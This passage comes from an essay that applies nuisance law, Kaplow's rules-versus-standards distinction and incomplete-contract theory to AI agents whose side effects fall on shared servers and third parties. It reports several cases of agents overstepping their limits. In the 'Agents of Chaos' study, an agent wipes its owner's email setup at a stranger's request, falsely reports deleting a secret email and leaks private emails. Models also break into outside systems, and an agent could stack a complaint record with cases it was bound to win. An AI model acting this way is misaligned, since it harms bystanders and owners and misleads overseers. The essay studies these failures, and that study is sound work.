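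Even with full information, it is not obvious how much to charge each agent. Suppose each failed request counts as 1 point of harm. If every agent is charged for the failures that would disappear if it left, each is charged 0.5 points a second. Those charges total 500 points a second, although the total harm is only 200. Dividing the harm equally means charging each agent 0.2. If the visit is worth 0.3 points a second to the agent's user, the equal share is too low, because the agent stays even though its departure would prevent a loss of 0.5. The higher charge makes the agent leave. But if all 1,000 agents leave at once, the site is left with unused capacity that could have served 600 of them without any failures.

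A charge that follows the load avoids this. As agents leave, the charge stays at 0.5 until the overload is gone and then drops to zero, so the rest can continue. Weil recommends a tax for harms like climate change because emissions are easy to measure, while tracing a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide is very hard. A website's operator can likewise count requests far more easily than find out whose request made a customer's page fail.

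Sites could charge agents money, although that would shut out some harmless users and give large companies an advantage. A quota is simpler. Dividing the 300 spare requests a second among 1,000 agents would allow each agent 0.3 a second, and nothing would fail. But the site has to know how many agents are coming, and on a quiet day the quota slows them unnecessarily.

Agents can also respond to the site's own signals without any agreement between their operators. Websites have a standard "too many requests" reply, which can include how long to wait. An agent that receives one should stop, even if its traffic is tiny, and should not get round the limit by switching to another address. It should also add a random delay before it returns, because otherwise a thousand agents told at the same time to wait 60 seconds will all come back at once.

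## Who judges what is reasonable, and can an agent do it?

An agent can learn a site's limit from a "too many requests" reply, but most of the people it affects send no such signal. Courts learn what neighbours mind when one of them sues, often years after the activity began, and the decision then guides other people in similar disputes. An agent has to decide before it acts, usually without having heard from anyone its action will affect.

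### Learning from complaints

A lawsuit gives the people who know most about a dispute a reason to tell a judge what they know. The doctor in *Sturges v Bridgman* knew better than any official how the noise of the confectioner's mortars affected his practice, and the confectioner knew best what it would cost to stop using them. After the decision, other people with noisy trades could predict how a judge would treat them, and many similar disputes never needed a trial. Courts have given the word "unreasonable" most of its meaning through a long series of such decisions.

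Kolt and colleagues describe early work on a similar approach for AI, in which a system consults past decisions when it faces a new case. On the shared servers, the company could record each complaint about a late report, with the ruling and the reasons for it. An agent planning a heavy job would look up the closest earlier case, and people would have to decide only disputes unlike any earlier one.

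This way of learning is slow compared with how fast agents act. If 10,000 copies of an agent each do something mildly harmful once an hour, and it takes three days for somebody to notice, complain and get a ruling, the copies will have done it 720,000 times by then. A designer could let the first plausible complaint pause the practice everywhere while someone investigates, much as a court can grant an injunction before trial. People who just dislike agents would sometimes abuse this, so the person complaining should have to show some sign of harm.

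The law also limits who can bring a private nuisance claim to court. The leading English authority is *Hunter v Canary Wharf*, the case about the tower and the television signals. Hundreds of local people sued, including spouses, children and lodgers who had no legal interest in their homes. The Court of Appeal would have let anyone sue who occupied a property as a home, but the House of Lords held by four to one that a claimant normally needs a right to the land, such as ownership or a tenancy. A lodger kept awake by a factory therefore has no claim in private nuisance, though the lodger's landlady may have one even if the noise does not disturb her.

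Lord Goff gave a practical reason for the restriction. Neighbours often settle these disputes by agreement, and a factory owner could not reach one if every member of every household had to consent. Lord Cooke, who dissented, thought that people who live in a house, including children, should be able to sue over serious interference with their home life. Since then the Human Rights Act 1998 has given some of these residents a claim against public bodies, but not against an ordinary company.

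Lord Goff's reason is about who can consent, which a designer can treat separately from who can complain. The person who controls a folder or a machine should be the one who gives an agent permission to disturb it. But a complaint form costs almost nothing to run, so there is little reason to close it to a temporary worker whose report arrived late, or to a customer who was waiting for the report. The harder cases are people who never discover that an agent was responsible, because they will not use a complaints system even if it is open to everyone.

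### Rules before the act, standards after it

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides much of the content afterwards, when it applies the standard to what the driver did. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a spill in a grocery shop. The law requires reasonable care, rather than a clean-up within three minutes, so somebody has to judge what reasonable care was in the circumstances.

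Trespass law relies mostly on rules, and nuisance law mostly on standards. Kaplow's main point was that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, because everyone has to work out what a standard means each time. Rules are therefore worth writing for things that happen often.

Agents can make a situation common enough to justify writing a rule for it. Suppose it takes 200 hours of staff time to write a rule on how far an agent may delay other teams. Under a standard, one job in 500 leads to a dispute that takes two hours to settle, an average of 0.004 hours per job. If the rule prevents these disputes, it will have saved the 200 hours after 50,000 jobs. One engineer running a job every night would take about 137 years to run that many, but a thousand agents each running ten jobs a day would take five days.

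Kaplow also pointed out that rules need not be simple. Rules for people tend to be simple because people cannot remember a speed limit with 200 exceptions for weather, traffic and type of vehicle. An agent could easily follow such a rule. A company could therefore turn much of what it has learned from complaints into detailed rules, and keep a standard for rare or new situations.

A judge in a nuisance case applies the standard afterwards, knowing how loud the noise was and how many people it woke. An agent applying the standard before it acts has to predict both, and then predict how somebody would judge the result. Having another model review the plan first could help, because the agent would receive a specific instruction instead of a vague one. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in 2017 that machines would do this for people too, by turning a general legal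 aim into what they called a microdirective for each situation. But the reviewing model must still judge reasonableness well.

### Gaps in contracts and in rewards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares a reward function to a contract. Economists have long held that no contract covers everything, because the parties cannot foresee every event, writing more terms takes time, and some of what they care about is too hard to measure or to prove to a court. Designers face the same difficulties when they write a reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect reward functions always to have gaps.

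Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then reconsidered the robot that breaks a vase while moving a box. A human mover's contract would not mention the vase either, but the mover would walk around it, knowing that the employer, other workers and, if necessary, a court would treat care for the customer's belongings as part of the job. Lawyers call this duty an implied term. It comes from the community around the contract, which the robot has no access to. They concluded that an agent needs some way to predict what that community would regard as implied.

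In their 1991 work on the economics of contracts, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying someone heavily for the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest, so paying less for that part can work better. In the running example, the agent throttles the nightly job once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.4. If the designer halves the reward for speed, a λ of just over 0.2 is enough. Designers who find λ hard to set could first check whether they are rewarding speed too much.

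Implied terms depend on a community that has views on the matter. Movers and their customers have had a long time to agree on how vases should be handled. But hardly anyone has a settled view on how often an agent may query a stranger's calendar, because no person would do it 600 times an hour. An agent looking for the norm may find none, or find one that people developed for much slower activity.

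### Asking which effects people mind

If neither a rule nor a norm settles the matter, the agent can ask. Too many questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so researchers have studied which ones are worth asking. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects* (2018), Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a method in which the agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it knows it may change, those it knows it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until someone says it may change them, and asks only about those that could affect its choice of plan.

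When it can ask only a few questions, it picks the ones that limit its regret, the value it might lose through not knowing the other answers. Suppose an agent needs disk space. A plan that touches nothing doubtful is worth 50, deleting some old logs would make the result worth 70, and deleting an archive would make it worth 100. It may ask one question:

- If it asks about the logs, the worst case is that the logs must stay and the archive could have gone. The agent then gets 50 when it could have had 100, a regret of 50.
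- If it asks about the archive, the worst case is that the archive must stay and the logs could have gone. The agent gets 50 when it could have had 70, a regret of 20.

It should therefore ask about the archive. The method never risks a forbidden side effect, provided that the list of features is complete.

People can also teach an agent without answering questions one at a time. Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein compared several kinds of feedback in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), including approving or rejecting single actions, correcting the agent as it works and demonstrating the task. The agent uses the feedback to learn a separate penalty for side effects. Learning from corrections has the same weakness as learning from lawsuits, because the agent may do some damage before anyone corrects it.

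These methods usually involve asking the user. A user can say whether their own archive matters, but their saying "I don't mind" matters little when the archive belongs to somebody else. The agent has to ask the owner about other people's property. If a delay would affect ten teams, the agent may have to rely on what those teams have said beforehand.

Some questions are better put to an adviser. Boeglin reproduces a decision procedure by Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI and law. If an action is clearly illegal, the system does not take it. If it may be illegal, the system gives a human or AI counsellor all the relevant information "in an unbiased way", and weighs the counsellor's opinion before deciding. The same procedure would work for actions that may be unreasonable. Giving an unbiased account would be hard for an agent, given how selectively Anthropic's models read the evidence when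 they broke into outside systems. Letting the counsellor inspect the disk or the logs directly would be safer.

Boeglin also notes that in 2025 ChatGPT's agent handled contestable decisions by asking the user to confirm anything consequential. He thinks this may have been wise at first but will not last, because users are not always available to answer and want an assistant that can act without their help.

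### What developers have written down

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a general description of how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models do more consequential things, they need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm in the new text means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action.

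The first half of that description resembles trespass, because a boundary holds regardless of the benefit of crossing it. The second half resembles nuisance, as does the value OpenAI calls care, which includes attending to affected people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms. Those norms are the kind of outside material that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted agents to use.

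The Model Spec's "chain of command" settles whose instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also had the agent and user agree on a scope of autonomy before a long task, including which side effects were acceptable. This is a sensible way to handle side effects that fall on the user, but the other people affected take no part in the agreement.

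Mowshowitz's main criticism of the updated Model Spec, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. Law reports are better in this respect. In *Fearn v Tate Gallery*, for example, five judges split three to two and explained why.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally favours good judgment over strict rules. It also sets a few hard constraints that no argument or instruction can override, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. It expects Claude to stay within what it has been asked and authorised to do, as a conscientious professional would, which is close to the rule on trespass. In most other cases, Claude should weigh harms against benefits, considering how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it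 affects and whether they consented. Much of this resembles the Restatement's list of factors for the gravity of a nuisance.

The constitution calls for particular caution with destructive actions. It says that pausing for human confirmation is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. It also says that it is better for Claude to report that a task cannot be done than to get around a safeguard, and it warns against concluding too readily that a situation is unreal.

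Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, relies more on rules. It ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

Documents this general can hardly specify how long an agent may delay another team's report, so someone closer to the servers has to decide that. They also don't show how models actually behave. OpenAI says that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure the difference between the spec and its models' behavior.

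Kolt and colleagues object that companies write such documents with too little public input or scrutiny. A neighbour can sue a factory for nuisance and argue that the accepted standard is wrong, and occasionally the neighbour wins and the standard changes. Someone harmed by an agent, by contrast, can complain to its developer but has no right to a reasoned answer.

### Do models judge reasonableness as people do?

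Patel and colleagues put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 500 people and 26 language models. One question, which could come up in a nuisance trial, was how many loud events a year a football field near a quiet neighbourhood may reasonably hold. For each question, about half the people said what number would be reasonable, and the rest said what number would be ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times, without writing out any reasoning.

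On the football field question, the models' answers were not systematically higher or lower than people's. A randomly chosen model answer was larger than a randomly chosen human one 52% of the time, counting ties as half. But the models agreed with one another much more than people did. Their answers were typically two events away from the middle answer, compared with five for people. The models also agreed more than people did on most of the questions. Nearly all the models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, as if the law contained such a rule.

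Less spread in a model's answers is not obviously a fault, since nuisance law also applies a single standard, the ordinary person's. But when people's answers range widely, the case is probably doubtful and the agent should ask. An agent that consults a model and gets the same number twenty times has no sign of that disagreement.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers match human judgment fairly well, and that no typical model answer was wildly different from people's. That is generous, since the median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, and the median model answer was 90. Model answers also tended to favour companies. They gave 5% as the share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features, where people gave 15%, and 30% as the chance that a company liable for pollution would pollute again,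 where people gave 50%. If this tendency extends to nuisance, a model may be too lenient towards the factory. However, the researchers did not design the questions to detect a bias towards companies, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether models respond to the same considerations as people. He repeated an experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger about accidents in which somebody failed to take a precaution. In some versions, 90% of people took the precaution, and in others 10% did. The precaution was either cheap or expensive compared with the harm it would prevent. Participants rated how negligent the person was on a 21-point scale. Arbel gave seven models 99 invented personas each and collected 5,529 usable answers.

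| What changed in the story | Change in people's ratings | Change in models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most people take the precaution, instead of few | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost, instead of too expensive | 1.11 (could be chance) | 4.41 |

Both models' and people's judgments depended more on what is usual than on costs and benefits, the reverse of what law textbooks teach. Custom affected the models' judgments about twice as much as people's, and cost about four times as much. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. A model is therefore suited to pointing out that a delay might upset someone, but its judgments are a poor basis for setting the penalty weight λ.

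Giving weight to custom also creates the same circularity as the locality principle. On a server where agents run most of the jobs, a model that judges by common practice will approve of whatever agents usually do.

Another of Arbel's experiments tested judgments of consent. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points, and a shop assistant lies about either the points or what the product is. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Models showed the same odd pattern but rated consent much lower. On a seven-point scale, their ratings were 2.42 for the lie about the points and 2.08 for the lie about the product, compared with 4.72 and 3.68 for people. An agent whose model rates consent this low would probably ask for permission too often, but that is a better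 mistake than deleting somebody's files without permission.

### Do agents act on what they can judge?

Answering a survey about other people's conduct is easier than behaving well during a task. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

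In one case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, Ash offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm twice and went ahead. Ash's owner could not use the agent's email until he reinstalled it by hand. The secret email was still on the provider's server, although Ash had reported deleting it.

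Ash's own description of the option suggests that the model could recognise a disproportionate step. It asked for confirmation, as the developers' documents recommend, but from the wrong person. The trespass test of who controlled the email account would have exposed the error. So would the nuisance test of avoidable harm, because Natalie could simply have changed her password.

Other agents carried out most requests from strangers, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. Ash gave a different researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number that was in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. The agents also refused some requests, including one to help send emails under a false identity. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures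 can happen, not to measure how often, so we can't infer the rate in ordinary use from their cases.

*Small agents should know what their tools do*, by Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych, tries to build the caution in. *Small agents should know what their tools do* labels every tool in a simulated office by its effect:

- Pure tools only calculate something.
- Read tools look at data without changing it, and the agent should not repeat them needlessly.
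- Write tools make changes that someone can correct later, and the agent should read the current data first.
- Destructive tools do something that nobody can take back, and the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it.

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. Labels like this let a program replay an agent's actions and check whether it followed the rules, without anyone having to judge what was reasonable. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training on correct examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on office tasks, and from 74% to 83% on an online shop that was not in its training.

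The model's caution transferred less well than its skill. It seemed to have tied the habit of confirming to particular tool names, and it lost much of that habit when the shop's tools were no longer present. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. No version learned to ask which contact the user meant when a name was ambiguous. Training on examples of what to avoid as well as what to do worked no better than training on examples of what to do, which suggests that a record of complaints alone may not be enough to teach an agent.

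The labels also describe only changes to data, so a search that slows a database for everyone else counts as a harmless read. They therefore cover the equivalent of trespass but not of nuisance. Catching the slowdown would require another label for heavy use of shared resources.

Larger models make related mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite an experiment in which leading agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of the episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Giving each action a unique key, so that the receiving system ignores duplicates, cut one such rate from 28% to 4% without improving the agent's judgment.

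Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, recommend this approach more generally. They treat the law on human agents as a list of harms to avoid and look for an engineering solution to each, such as limits in the interface an agent uses to reach another company's system. If Railway's interface had required confirmation before deleting a volume, PocketOS might have kept its database whatever the coding agent judged reasonable. An interface can enforce a boundary, but it is less help with a standard, because applying a standard requires judging questions such as whether tonight's delay is worth causing.

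### Is law a good guide for agents?

Boeglin considers several general objections to modelling an AI system's conduct on law, including that law is flawed and tends to protect people who already have wealth and power. He replies that the remedy is to reform the law for everyone, and that every alternative set of norms is harder to apply or has a weaker claim to legitimacy. This reply works well for laws that an agent must obey, but less well for doctrines that a designer borrows as a model, because a designer who finds *Hunter* unfair can let a lodger complain about an agent without waiting for Parliament. But if designers keep only the doctrines they like, their standard loses legitimacy because they can no longer say that it came from the courts.

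Another objection is that law is incomplete, because it forbids some actions but rarely determines which permitted action to choose. Boeglin thinks this would be a serious problem if AI systems acted independently, but he expects nearly all of them to act for a person or company, whose wishes would settle the choice. That does little to limit side effects, because the user may be happy to let strangers bear them. Boeglin accepts that ethical commitments beyond the law also have a place, and Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound.

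Obeying every law might also paralyse an agent. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and Boeglin agrees that nobody can comply with them all. He suggests that an agent focus on serious risks of breaking laws that carry real penalties and are regularly enforced. Sensible people behave this way, but an agent that did so would need a separate rule for small harms spread over many victims, which officials rarely pursue.

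The last objection is that law was made for humans. For example, rules against conflicts of interest exist because people are tempted to serve themselves, and an AI system may have no such temptation. Boeglin answers that its developer might, and could build in a bias that outsiders would struggle to detect. He concedes that some legal rules may fit AI badly and that the question needs more attention. He also quotes the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who complained that a proposal to give data companies the duties of a trusted adviser did not account for the companies' speed, automation and scale, but his replies do not really address her point.

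Speed is the most serious difference for side effects, because much of the law tacitly relies on people being slow. Suppose a town must answer any resident's request for public documents. Writing a request takes half an hour, so few residents send more than one or two. An agent asked to find out everything about a planning decision could send 400 in a minute. At four hours each, they would occupy a clerk for most of a working year. Every request would be lawful and sensible on its own. Officials can sometimes refuse an abusive series of requests, but only after they recognize it as abusive. Mistakes multiply in the same way, and Desai and Riedl warn that agents may err at a higher rate and with worse consequences than people do.

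A designer can restore some of the slowness of human action by capping how often an agent may do something that a person could do only occasionally. The cap could start near the rate a busy person would manage and rise when the people affected say they can cope. The agent would lose some speed, but mostly where speed causes the harm.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that existing law did not anticipate agents of superhuman speed and ability, and that such agents will also use, interpret and help write the law, so they may change the rules that are supposed to guide them. Similarly, an agent on the shared servers could fill the record of complaints with minor cases that its own team was bound to win, and other agents would later read them as precedents. If AI models also decided the complaints, the teams' idea of a reasonable delay might shift without any person agreeing to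 it. The company could have models sort the complaints and suggest answers, but have people decide any case that will count as a precedent.
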